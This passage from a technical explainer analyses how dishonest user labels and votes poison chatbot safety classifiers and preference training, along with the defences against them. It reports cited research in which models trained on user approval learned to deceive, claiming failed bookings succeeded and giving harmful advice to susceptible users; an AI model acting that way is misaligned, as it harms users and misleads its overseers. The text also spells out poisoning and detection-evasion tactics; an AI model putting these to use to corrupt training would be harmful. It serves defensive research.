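| Subtle insults | 100 | Gaslight trolls | 100 | 100% |

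The real rate of false labels on subtle insults is probably a little below 100%, because some of the helpers' insults are subtle too. Annotators found figurative language in 11% of the standard messages. If five or six of the helpers' 50 insults count as subtle, about 95% of the labels on subtle insults are false.

Lowering the threshold doesn't correct for these labels, because the chance that a user mislabels an insult depends on its text. A classifier that learned the labels perfectly would give a subtle insult zero probability of being unsafe, the same as "hi how are you?", so no threshold could separate the two. A developer who knew only the average flip rates, 67% for insults and zero for safe text, would expect the ranking of messages to survive because the rates add up to less than 1, and would lower the threshold to about 0.17.

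Ju and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of correctly labelled examples of this kind of text in the data. This misleads a filter that uses cross-validation. Their published benchmark commands use three folds, so each checking model trains on about 133 messages: about 67 subtle insults marked safe, 33 blunt insults marked unsafe, and 33 small-talk messages marked safe. When the model checks a subtle insult from the remaining fold, it has trained on dozens of similar messages marked safe and hardly any marked unsafe. It predicts "safe", which matches the troll's label, so the filter keeps the message.

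The check removes or changes more of the helpers' labels than the trolls'. Suppose the model misses 42% of blunt insults, as the classifier from standard training probably did. It then classifies as safe 21 of the 50 messages that helpers correctly labeled "unsafe". Removing those 21 messages leaves 100 false labels among 179, or 56% instead of 50%. Flipping their labels to "safe" raises the number of false labels from 100 to 121. Either way, the final classifier trains on fewer insults labeled unsafe than it would without the filter.

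Soft bootstrapping avoids this damage because it never deletes a label. With β = 0.8, a helper's "unsafe" label keeps at least 80% of its weight, however confident the classifier is that the message is safe. But when the classifier agrees with a troll's "safe" label, blending in the classifier's prediction hardly changes the label, so the method can't help either.

### The filter that found most of the trolls

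The results for per-user removal don't fit this explanation well. In gaslight runs, it had 100% precision and 63% recall, so it removed about 63 of the 100 false labels and no helpers. That should have left 137 training messages, 37 of them with false labels, which is a much cleaner set than the original. Yet the error was 38%, compared with 21% when all 100 false labels stayed in.

The same figures imply that the trolls didn't always mislead the held-out models. If the developer rejects users when the models disagree with more than half of their ten labels, the models would have to label about 60% of the trolls' insults unsafe to catch 63% of gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues took precision and recall from their best models, whereas the error rates are averages. Perhaps the held-out models learned the trolls' false labels in most runs but not in the best ones.

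The validation set may also be to blame, though this is conjecture. Here is the earlier example of an uncorrected validation set, with 12 messages from helpers and 12 from gaslight trolls, extended to a classifier that has learned the trolls' lie:

| Classifier | Validation labels matched | Error on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Flags blunt insults but not subtle ones | 24 of 24 | 0% |
| Flags both | 12 of 24 | 0% |
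| Flags nothing | 18 of 24 | 50% |

With standard training, the training and validation sets contain the same pattern of false labels, so early stopping favours a classifier that has learned that pattern and still flags blunt insults. Per-user removal takes most of the false labels out of the training set but leaves them in the validation set. The classifier may then learn to flag subtle insults too, which lowers its validation score below that of a version that flags nothing. Early stopping could therefore keep a version from the first few passes, before the classifier has learned to flag much. Toner's argument for stopping on noisy labels assumes that both sets have the same kind of label noise, which is no longer true once a developer filters only the training set.

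Ju and colleagues correct the validation set before the final round of training. However, their published commands correct it using the version of the model with the best plain accuracy on the uncorrected labels. If that version flags nothing as unsafe, its predictions match every label from the trolls and differ from half of the helpers' labels. With θ below one half, per-user removal would then delete the helpers from the validation set and keep the trolls. The precision and recall figures wouldn't show this if they describe only the training set.

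This explanation depends on how the software calculates accuracy. The commands load positive and negative examples as two datasets. If that split follows the users' labels, and the software averages the accuracy on the two datasets instead of pooling the messages, the classifier that flags both kinds of insult scores 67% and the one that flags nothing scores 50%. Early stopping would then usually choose the right classifier, and the validation set would explain much less.

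Poor tuning may have added to the error, since Ju and colleagues also chose settings such as θ on those 24 messages, which come from only two or three users. Chance is a less likely cause. If the error varied by about 20 percentage points from run to run, two averages of ten runs would differ by 17 points or more only about 6% of the time. All five filters also did worse than standard training, although they aren't five independent tests because they all rely on held-out predictions.

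Results from the individual runs would help settle the question. Seven runs in which the classifier flagged nothing and three with an error of 8% would give an average error of 37%, close to the published figure, whereas an error of 38% in every run would suggest another cause. Another test would be to repeat the experiment with a correctly labelled validation set, like Ilagan's.

### Why 21% may be too low

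When Ju and colleagues flipped half of all labels, the classifier did no better than guessing. Half the labels are also false in a gaslight run, but the error with standard training was only 21%, probably because the test set contains only standard text, which the gaslight trolls didn't mislabel. The 21% therefore measures how much their false labels on subtle insults affect the classification of blunt ones, not how many subtle insults get through, which is presumably what a gaslight troll would care about.

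Suppose the classifier misses 42% of blunt insults and 90% of subtle ones, but makes no mistakes on safe text. On a test set of 100 safe texts and 100 insults, half blunt and half subtle, it would miss 66 insults, for an error of 33%. If all the insults were subtle, the error would be 45%, close to guessing. The 90% is an assumption, but a high figure seems likely for a classifier trained on about 100 subtle insults marked safe and perhaps five marked unsafe.

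The 5% error with oracle removal is misleading for the same reason. Deleting the gaslight trolls' messages also deletes nearly all the subtle insults, so the classifier never learns to recognize them. Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier without adversarial text, and it did poorly on such text even though its training labels were correct. A developer who knew which users were gaslight trolls should flip their labels instead of deleting their messages. That would produce 100 correctly labelled subtle insults, which Dinan and colleagues had to run a contest to collect.

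Adding adversarial text to the SafetyMix test set would be easy, because Ju and colleagues already use such text for training. It might also change the ranking of the methods. A filter that deleted some gaslight trolls might noticeably improve results on subtle insults but not on blunt ones, and the current test set would not show that improvement.

### Latent class analysis and users who never vary

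LCA, which infers users' habits from several people's labels on the same messages, can't use labels from someone who always gives the same one. It relies on differences in how a user labels the two groups of messages. If someone marks everything safe, the probability of a "safe" label is 1 for both groups. In the formula for a message's group, their label multiplies each group's term by 1, so it doesn't affect the estimate of which group the message belongs to.

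Ilagan's software requires every user to give each label at least once. He suggests deleting users who don't, provided that enough data remains. Deleting a troll who always answers "safe" loses no information and is much better than letting the troll vote. If half the users always answer "safe" and the rest always label correctly, a majority vote of five users labels about half the insults safe.

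The deletion also removes honest people who happened to see nothing unsafe. If 10% of messages are unsafe, about 12% of users with 20 labels each will have no unsafe messages. These users' labels were correct, but nothing in the model distinguishes them from the trolls' labels.

When most users are trolls, deleting them leaves too few labels to compare. If 45 of the 50 users in Ilagan's design always answer "safe" and are deleted, 58% of the 200 messages have no labels left, and only about 14 messages have two or more.

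Software that starts with a weak assumption that each user is honest, such as Pullin and colleagues', can keep these users but gives them a little undeserved influence. Suppose a user marks 20 messages safe, of which 14 are safe and six are unsafe. After adding the imaginary labels described earlier, the software estimates that this user has an 85% chance of labeling a safe message "safe" and a 66% chance of labeling an unsafe one "safe". Each "safe" label from this user then multiplies the odds that a message is safe by 1.3. Five such users labeling the same message "safe" would nearly quadruple the odds, although their labels carry no information.

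A more careful troll could label small talk and blunt insults correctly and lie only about subtle insults, which would make the troll harder for LCA to detect. If subtle insults are rare, that troll's estimated labelling habits look almost like a helper's.

### Spammers who vote for their own mail

Spammers who used hijacked webmail accounts to vote "not spam" on spam are a close real-world counterpart to the gaslight troll. Ramachandran and colleagues named this a "vote gaming attack". The false votes let a spammer's internet addresses keep sending for longer before the filter blocks them.

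They find the accounts by clustering, which suits this attack because the same attacker controls all of them. Ramachandran (2011), in *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, notes that a bot can't act independently of the other bots in its network. If the method's false positive rate of 0.17% applies to honest accounts, a provider with 100 million of them would wrongly flag 170,000. Ignoring those users' votes would do little harm, but closing their accounts would be serious.

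In June 2010, Microsoft sued a Connecticut man and several associates and companies over a scheme aimed at Hotmail, its webmail service. The company alleged that the defendants had opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate, according to *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), a post by the manager of Microsoft's safety services.

The complaint, as reported in MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, alleges that the defendants moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate then allegedly cited the resulting statistics to Microsoft as evidence that the mail wasn't spam, and Microsoft unblocked it. If this is accurate, the false votes misled Microsoft's staff as well as its filter. Virus Bulletin (2010), a security publication, took the case as a warning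 to anyone whose spam filter learns from users.

The alleged prices show that requiring an account gives little protection. *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010) reports that one defendant allegedly sold verified Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. A website named in the suit offered to solve, for as little as $2 per thousand, the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups. At these prices, a spammer can abandon each account after a few votes, which leaves per-user methods with only a short record of each account.

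Google had the same problem with Gmail. Bursztein describes at least four large attempts by spammers, between late November 2017 and early 2018, to skew its spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He says some of the most advanced groups try this regularly. His account is evidence of how often spammers attack the filter, but he doesn't report how much any attempt changed it.

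Email does have one advantage over chatbot messages, which is that spammers send nearly identical copies to many people. Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, built a filter around this. Their system works roughly as follows:

1. It gives near-duplicate messages the same signature, so that small changes in wording don't hide a campaign.
2. It adds up the trust scores of the trusted users who have reported messages with that signature as spam.
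3. It blocks the campaign if the total passes a threshold.
4. It raises the trust of users whose reports agree with those of other trusted users, at most once per time period, so that nobody can gain a high score in a hurry.

"Not spam" reports don't enter the total in step 2. They only affect how much the system trusts its users, so a new account can't clear a message just by reporting it as "not spam". In simulated attacks, Zheleva and colleagues found that damage stayed within reasonable limits unless the attacker controlled most of the accounts. Their tests on real email involved no attackers, so these simulations are the only evidence that the system resists attacks.

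The signatures wouldn't help much with veiled insults, because each insult may be different and only its writer may ever label it. But a chatbot developer could copy the unequal treatment of votes and let a "safe" label from an unknown user count for less than an "unsafe" one. This would weaken gaslight trolls and safe trolls but give unsafe trolls more influence. It would also make the classifier more likely to flag harmless messages.

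### Possible remedies

A developer needs some information that gaslight trolls don't control. The simplest check is to look for users who have never marked anything unsafe. On SafetyMix, deleting these users should remove every gaslight troll and almost no helpers. If half of a helper's messages are unsafe, only about one helper in 1,000 would have ten safe messages in a row. This rule should come close to oracle removal in gaslight runs, but Ju and colleagues didn't include it.

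The rule would work much less well on a real chatbot. If 10% of messages are unsafe, 35% of honest users who label ten messages will have seen no unsafe ones, and each user would have to label about 44 messages to bring that share below 1%. In BlenderBot 3's standard conversations, crowdworkers found only 0.59% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate. At that rate, each user would have to label about 780 messages. A troll can also defeat the rule by marking one greeting unsafe.

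The developer can check users faster with hidden test items, which are messages whose correct labels are already known. Ju and colleagues used one with their paid crowdworkers. Someone who always answers "safe" will fail every test with an unsafe message, but a troll who lies only about subtle insults will pass tests that use blunt ones. Honest users will also fail some tests that use subtle insults. If they recognise 70% of such insults, about 3% of them will miss three in a row.

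Crowdworkers are easier to test than people chatting. A gaslight troll in SafetyMix labels only their own messages, so they would never see a test. To test users of a chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the developer would have to send them deliberately offensive replies, which is hard to justify when some of them are vulnerable.

If other people label a message, its writer no longer decides whether it counts as safe. Suppose 20% of users always answer "safe" and five randomly chosen users label each insult. If the honest users always recognise an insult, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they recognise only 70% of subtle insults, the majority is right about those only 61% of the time. Extra labels therefore help least with subtle text, which is what the developer most needs help labelling. LCA would do better than a majority vote by learning to ignore the trolls, but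 with the extra effort and loss of privacy that Ilagan acknowledges.

A classifier trained on other data, like the one that Ju and colleagues used on deployment data, can check the labels without learning from users' false ones. It doesn't have to be very accurate if the developer also considers each user's whole record. Suppose it flags 40% of subtle insults and 3% of the messages that helpers mark safe. Rejecting every user who has at least two flags among ten messages they labeled safe would catch 95% of gaslight trolls and wrongly reject about 3% of helpers. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors would cluster more.

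The rule misses most trolls if they learn what the classifier misses, as crowdworkers did in the contest that Dinan and colleagues ran. If the classifier flags only 10% of the trolls' insults, the developer catches 26% of the trolls. A developer can slow trolls' learning by not telling users how the classifier scored their messages. Bursztein gives similar advice for any system that attackers can probe.

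An outside check is also useful on text that users have approved. When training on feedback failed to make a small version of BlenderBot safer, Xu and colleagues suggested two reasons: the reward model covers much besides safety, and messages with a thumbs up might still include unsafe ones. They didn't test the second explanation, and careless users could approve unsafe text as easily as dishonest users could.

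Trusted examples of subtle abuse have the best evidence behind them, because they supply what a gaslight run lacks. Such examples greatly improved the classifier that Dinan and colleagues trained. But that training set had no false labels, so the result doesn't show how many trusted examples would outweigh a large group of gaslight trolls. If every example had equal weight, the developer would need more than 100 trusted ones to outweigh the 100 false labels in a SafetyMix run. The developer could instead give 25 trusted examples five times the normal weight, or use them only to train the models that check the users' labels.

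Trusted examples can also stop a damaged classifier from reaching users. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must get right before launch. To detect the damage from a gaslight attack, that set has to include subtle insults, or it will have the same gap as the SafetyMix test set. If it has 100 subtle insults, a drop from 60 caught to 45 would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

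He also recommends comparing the old and new classifiers' output on the same traffic, and limiting how much of the training data a small group of users can supply. The limit wouldn't affect SafetyMix's gaslight trolls, who each send only about ten messages. The comparison is more useful, but patient trolls could shift the classifier by a point or two at each retraining without raising an alarm. Comparing each new classifier with a fixed older version, as well as with the previous one, would reveal that slow decline.

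## When users' votes train the language model itself

Developers also use votes to train the language model that writes the chatbot's replies. While a false label might make a safety classifier let an insult through, a false vote can make the language model more likely to write an insult, a false claim or insecure code in its replies to other people.

Liars have less control over the text in this setting, because they have to get the model to write something harmful before they can vote for it. But the damage is harder to find. A developer can test a classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, but no test covers every question that people might ask a language model, and false votes may change only a few of the answers.

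BlenderBot 3x learned from votes indirectly, through a reward model. Newer methods can skip that step and adjust the language model's probabilities directly.

### How one vote changes the model

A language model gives every possible reply y to a prompt x some probability, written π(y | x). Before training on votes, the developer saves a copy of the model, called the reference model. The quantity

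r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

then measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began. It is 0 if nothing has changed, positive if the reply has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and others published in 2024, learns from single votes, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Hillel and colleagues write its loss for one vote as

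loss = 1 − σ(f × β × [r(x, y) − z₀(x)])

Here f is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β sets how sharply the loss responds to changes in the model. z₀ is the average of r over the replies the model would now give to this prompt, so it measures how far the model has drifted overall.

Suppose the model gives a false answer 10% of the time, training has just begun and β = 1. Both r and z₀ are 0, so the loss is 0.5. If a troll gives the false answer a thumbs up, doubling the answer's probability to 20% raises r to 0.69 and cuts the loss to about 0.33, ignoring a small change in z₀. If an honest user gives it a thumbs down instead, halving its probability to 5% cuts the loss by the same amount. At the start of training, one false vote therefore cancels one honest vote on the same answer.

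Later votes on the same answer have less effect. A vote's effect, measured by how fast the loss changes with r, is 0.25 at the start and 0.10 once the answer has become eight times as likely. It is also 0.10 when a troll votes for an answer that honest votes have already cut to an eighth of its original probability. Trolls therefore lose much of their influence when honest users heavily outvote them on the same answer.

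A vote affects more than the reply it was for. The probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt add up to 100%, so making one more likely makes others less likely. The model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so its answers to similar questions change too. And training reinforces the whole reply, so a thumbs up for an answer with one correct statement and one false one makes both more likely.

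Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of replies, one of which a person preferred. If y_w is the preferred reply and y_l the other one, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)])

In DPO, a false vote swaps the preferred and rejected replies. Unlike KTO, DPO gives the most weight to votes that contradict what the model has learned. If training has already made the better reply eight times as likely relative to the worse one, a troll's vote for the worse reply gets a weight of 0.89 with β = 1, compared with 0.11 for an honest vote. This suggests that isolated false votes should do more harm under DPO than under KTO, although the one direct comparison, described below, suggests the opposite.

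### Planting false claims with votes

Hillel and colleagues tested an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can choose prompts and vote but can't edit the replies or the training data. They mixed the attacker's votes with ordinary feedback from a public dataset. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. They used KTO to train Zephyr, a language model with seven billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5, a model of about the same size.

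The attacker tried to promote three things: claims about an imaginary animal called a wag, false financial news, and code that leaves out a security check on web connections. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to choose between a correct and a false or insecure answer, and also put open-ended questions to it:

| What the attacker promoted | Chosen when the model had two options | Produced in open-ended answers |
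|---|---|---|
| Claims about an imaginary animal | 51% to 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the claim about the animal only 5% of the time. Two versions of the attack raised this to 51% and 65%. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the weaker version took the model from almost always rejecting the claim to choosing it about as often as chance. For the financial news, the starting figure was 34%, because the model already tended to make up answers to such questions.

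Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. A developer who ran only this kind of test before releasing the model would probably miss the attack.

Being able to act only through prompts and votes limited the attacker. When Hillel and colleagues put the same share of false examples directly into the training data, the model chose the false claims 97% of the time and produced them in 93% of open-ended answers.

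#### Why adding honest votes may not help

The attack's success depended mostly on the number of false votes, not their share of the total. With the financial news, 100 false votes were enough for a statistically significant effect. When the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples, so that only about 1% of the data was false, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and others that also found that the number of malicious examples matters more than their proportion.

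Their explanation is that the false votes all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary votes are mostly about other things and so don't counteract them. Gaslight trolls have the same advantage in SafetyMix, where hardly anyone else labels subtle insults. The false votes are 1% of all votes but may be nearly all the votes on that subject. The rare complaints about refusals in *WildReward* had a similarly large effect.

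A large service can't rely on its size to protect it from dishonest votes. Honest votes protect a subject only if they are cast on that subject or something close to it. Thousands of people might correct a lie about a famous politician, but perhaps nobody would vote on questions about a small company or an obscure medicine.

#### Limits of the experiment

The results are much weaker for open-ended answers, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. The researchers tried training sets of up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40% (2,000) of the votes false, and the model still went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news. With 5,000 false votes out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The claim that a few hundred votes are enough therefore applies to two-choice questions and insecure code, but not to false claims in open-ended answers.

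Hillel and colleagues suggest that code was easier because the model could already write the insecure version, so the votes only had to make it more common. Inventing an animal means overriding what the model has learned. If this is right, an attacker could more easily reinforce a model's existing bad behavior than teach it new falsehoods. Abusive language would probably count as existing behavior, but the researchers didn't test it.

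DPO was also harder to attack, though not immune. The false claim reached 11% in two-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers, but it is unclear from the paper whether 11% is the rate or the increase. The paper calls these effects comparable to those of KTO, yet with KTO the claim reached 51% to 65% on the same kind of question.

The researchers trained only small models and didn't test a defence that tracks who cast each vote. If one account cast all 100 votes on the same subject, a per-user check should detect it easily. A developer could also limit each account to five counted votes per subject, so the attacker would need 20 accounts. But 20 accounts would have cost only 30 cents at the lowest price alleged in the Hotmail lawsuit.

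#### What this means for commercial chatbots

How much of this applies to a commercial chatbot depends on how its developer uses the votes. Hillel and colleagues write that providers periodically update their models using feedback from ordinary users, and they cite OpenAI's April 2025 post about sycophancy in GPT-4o, the model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have private safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate. They also contacted major providers about the attack.

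*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies may want to train on votes because a model that earns more favorable votes may keep people using the product. Votes can't change a model if the developer uses them only to monitor quality. They can do much more harm if the developer trains on them directly with KTO, and less if they are one of several signals and a person or another model checks them first. To estimate the risk to a particular chatbot, an outsider would need to know how its developer uses votes and how much weight they carry.

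### Users who praise harmful answers

The attack on Zephyr was an experiment, but Liu and colleagues found real users praising harmful answers. They noticed this while reading conversations, which shows that it happens but not how often.

Their other results suggest that it is a small part of all feedback. They labelled about 110 conversations turn by turn and found that praise of any kind was rare, while complaints were common in later turns. Since requests that led to praise were only slightly more toxic than average, most praise was probably for ordinary help.

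The problem also seems to depend on why people use the chatbot. On LMSYS, where people go to compare and test models, the requests that led to praise had the lowest average quality, and many were attempts to get harmful answers. On WildChat, where people mostly use the chatbot for everyday tasks, such requests had the highest average quality. A rate measured on one site may therefore not hold on another.

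Users don't seem to punish refusals much. The chatbots refused about 2.5% of the time on LMSYS and less than 1% on WildChat, and these rates were nearly the same for replies that drew praise, replies that drew complaints and randomly chosen replies. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found few complaints about rightful refusals.

An exact rate would be hard to get because software often misses feedback that users give in words. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to look for feedback in whole conversations. It found 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 61% of the turns it flagged did contain feedback. A count of praise for harmful answers would have similar errors, plus any mistakes in deciding which answers were harmful.

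Even rare praise could matter if the developer trains on it. Earlier researchers trained models to give more replies like those users had praised and fewer like those users had complained about. Liu and colleagues found that this can make a model worse, and warn that no one should encourage some of the praised replies. Honest users also seldom type the elaborate prompts that people use to get around safety rules, so the votes on replies to such prompts may come mainly from people who want the harmful answer.

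### Users whom the model has misled

Some users sincerely approve of a bad answer because the model has deceived or manipulated them. Williams and colleagues list deliberate attempts to corrupt the model as a separate cause of bad feedback. In their experiments with simulated users, repeated training with KTO taught models to say whatever earned approval. One model told users it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed. In therapy-like conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, yet the model learned to recognise those users and give them harmful advice while treating the others properly.

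These users vote honestly, so a per-user filter might well find nothing wrong with them. A person who believes the tickets are booked has good reason to press thumbs up. The developer has to check the model's behaviour as well as the voter's honesty, for example by comparing the model's messages to the user with the booking system's records.

Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, but the booking model then stopped lying and began talking users out of booking at all, which was harder to detect. Adding safety examples didn't help much either, even when they made up 75% of the training data. All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, so the results show that these failures are possible but don't measure how common they are.

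### Training methods that allow for false votes

Several recent defences keep the votes but change how the model learns from them. The ones below use comparisons between two answers, as DPO does, so a developer who has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on single answers would need to adapt them.

#### Estimating how likely each vote is to be false

Older versions of DPO for noisy data assume that every comparison has the same chance of being false. One of them, rDPO, removes the bias that false comparisons cause, much as the correction by Natarajan and colleagues does for classifiers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which lets that chance vary from one comparison to another.

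The method assumes that a person first forms a true preference, and that something then flips it with probability ε. If p is the probability that the recorded preference is the true one according to the model, the probability of recording it is

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

This is the same mixture as for false safety labels with equal flip rates in both directions. FA-DPO's loss is the negative logarithm of this mixture.

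If the model assigns a recorded preference only a 10% chance of being right, ordinary DPO pushes the model towards that preference with a strength of 0.90, taking β = 1. With FA-DPO, the push falls to 0.11 if the estimated chance of a flip is 30%, and to zero if it is 50%. At 80%, the push is 0.07 in the opposite direction. A comparison that is probably false can therefore still be useful for training, just as a consistent liar's labels are useful in latent class analysis.

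FA-DPO estimates ε from three properties of the two answers: their length, their probability under the model, and how much training has changed that probability. It uses six numbers, the average and the difference between the two answers for each property. Training alternates between improving the estimate of ε and improving the language model.

The paper proves that, if the flip probabilities are right and data is unlimited, training on the false preferences produces the same model as training on the true ones. It also proves that the estimate of ε quickly approaches the best one if the language model already predicts true preferences accurately. Neither proof covers the case where the flip probabilities and the language model both start out wrong.

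In the experiments, the researchers flipped some of the preferences in a public dataset and measured how often the trained model gave the truly preferred answer the higher score:

| Model | Preferences flipped | Ordinary DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | None | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
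| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 40% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

When 40% of preferences were flipped, models trained with FA-DPO also wrote better answers than models trained with ordinary DPO. Another language model compared each model's answers with those the same model gave before preference training, and FA-DPO's win rate was 5 to 24 percentage points higher.

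These gains are large, but the flips were unusually easy to recognise. The researchers flipped a preference whenever the output of a rule, which used the same kinds of features as FA-DPO, passed a fixed threshold. They made the test somewhat harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. Even so, its accuracy with Pythia was higher when 40% of preferences were flipped (70.8%) than when 10% were (67.2%), which suggests that the pattern was easy to find.

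Real liars may not leave such a pattern. If trolls mislabel only answers about one group of people, and those answers are of ordinary length, the six numbers do little to help FA-DPO identify the false votes. FA-DPO avoids the impossibility result from Im and Grigas only by assuming that these numbers predict which votes are false, so its guarantee depends on that assumption.

#### Limiting the harm from a known number of false votes

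In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume that the attacker has flipped at most K comparisons, which the attacker can choose freely, and that the developer knows K. They don't try to work out which votes are false.

Their analysis covers a simple kind of model that describes each answer with a fixed list of numbers, called features, and learns only how much weight to give each one. For such a model, flipping a comparison always changes its push on training by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The size of that change is

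s = β × (the distance between the two answers' features)

The developer can therefore calculate before training how much harm flipping each comparison could do. This score doesn't depend on whether someone has actually flipped the comparison. Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores, while Soft-Trim-K keeps them but reduces their weight.

The paper proves that, whichever K comparisons the attacker flips, the overall push on the model differs from what honest data would give by at most

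[K × s₍K+1₎ + (sum of the K highest scores)] / N + K × s₍K+1₎ / (N − K)

where N is the number of comparisons and s₍K+1₎ is the highest score left after trimming. The first part covers the cost of deleting honest data, and the second covers flips that survive.

This bound is larger than the one for ordinary DPO, so it doesn't show that trimming helps. With ordinary DPO, K flips can change the push by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, and the Trim-K bound includes that amount and adds to it. For example, if N = 1,000, K = 100, the 100 highest scores add up to 150 and the next score is 1, the bound is 0.15 for ordinary DPO and 0.36 for Trim-K. The paper also gives a tighter bound that uses the actual effect of deleting the honest data, which can be much smaller. But it notes that its guarantees don't rank the methods, so the evidence for trimming comes from the experiments.

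Yang and his co-authors used 160,000 comparisons of online posts and flipped 48,000 of them, or 30%. They measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on honest data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the highest scores, the distance was 0.155 with ordinary DPO, 0.064 with Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 with Trim-K. This attack is the most favourable case for Trim-K, because Trim-K deletes the comparisons with the highest scores.

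A second attack aimed at a particular result instead. Combining trimming with a penalty for moving far from the starting model gave a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone, so trimming helped by only about 9%. In further tests on three datasets, the combined methods did better than ordinary DPO when the attacker could flip 20% to 30% of comparisons, but with smaller attacks the defence could do more harm than good.

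The developer also has to choose K without knowing how many votes are false. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method needlessly deletes honest data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) helps a little by proving that the number of votes an attacker must flip grows at least in proportion to how strongly the honest data pulls the model away from the attacker's goal.

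#### Asking for many comparisons of the same thing

Both of these methods work with a fixed collection of votes. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, studies a system that keeps asking people for new comparisons as it learns. For each behaviour, the system asks m times whether people prefer it to a fixed reference, then calculates how often they do. The attacker can change at most C of those m answers, and the developer knows C.

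The defence raises every average slightly before the system learns from it:

adjusted average = average + [C / (C + m)] × (1 − average)

If the system collects 900 answers, the attacker can change 100 of them, and the average is 0.40, the adjustment raises the average to 0.46. Low averages get the largest increase because an attacker may have caused them. This makes the system more likely to keep trying a behaviour that might be good, instead of dropping it after a run of false votes.

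The paper guarantees that the system will very probably learn behaviour close to the best possible, but only if m is at least

32 × C × √d / (α × ε₀)

where d measures how complicated people's preferences could be, ε₀ is the precision the system needs, and α measures how clearly differences in quality show up in people's choices.

This condition is very demanding. The researchers tested the method on an agent moving around an 11-by-11 grid, with d = 605, α = 0.196 and ε₀ = 0.0025. At these values, the condition allows the attacker to change at most about one answer in 1.6 million. The paper's formula for m gives about eight trillion comparisons for each behaviour the system asks about.

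With the defence, the agent under attack made the best move 97.72% of the time, the same as with no attack and no defence. But an attack of this size would change each average by less than a millionth, so an agent without the defence would almost certainly have done just as well under attack. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether the adjustment works. The setting is also very different from a chatbot's, where a reply usually gets at most one vote.

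#### Adding information about who voted

None of these defences uses the voter's identity. FA-DPO uses the answers, Trim-K uses the features of each pair, and the online method uses the average over many comparisons. If one account casts 100 false votes, all three treat them as if they came from 100 different people.

A developer could add this information without changing the methods much. FA-DPO could estimate the chance of a flip partly from how often the same account has disagreed with held-out predictions, as per-user filters do for classifiers. Limiting votes per account would also make it easier to choose K. If the developer counts at most five votes from any account and expects no more than 20 hostile accounts, K is 100. These combinations would still need testing, and they would have the same trouble as per-user methods with new accounts, liars who vote honestly until they are trusted,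 and people who sincerely disagree.
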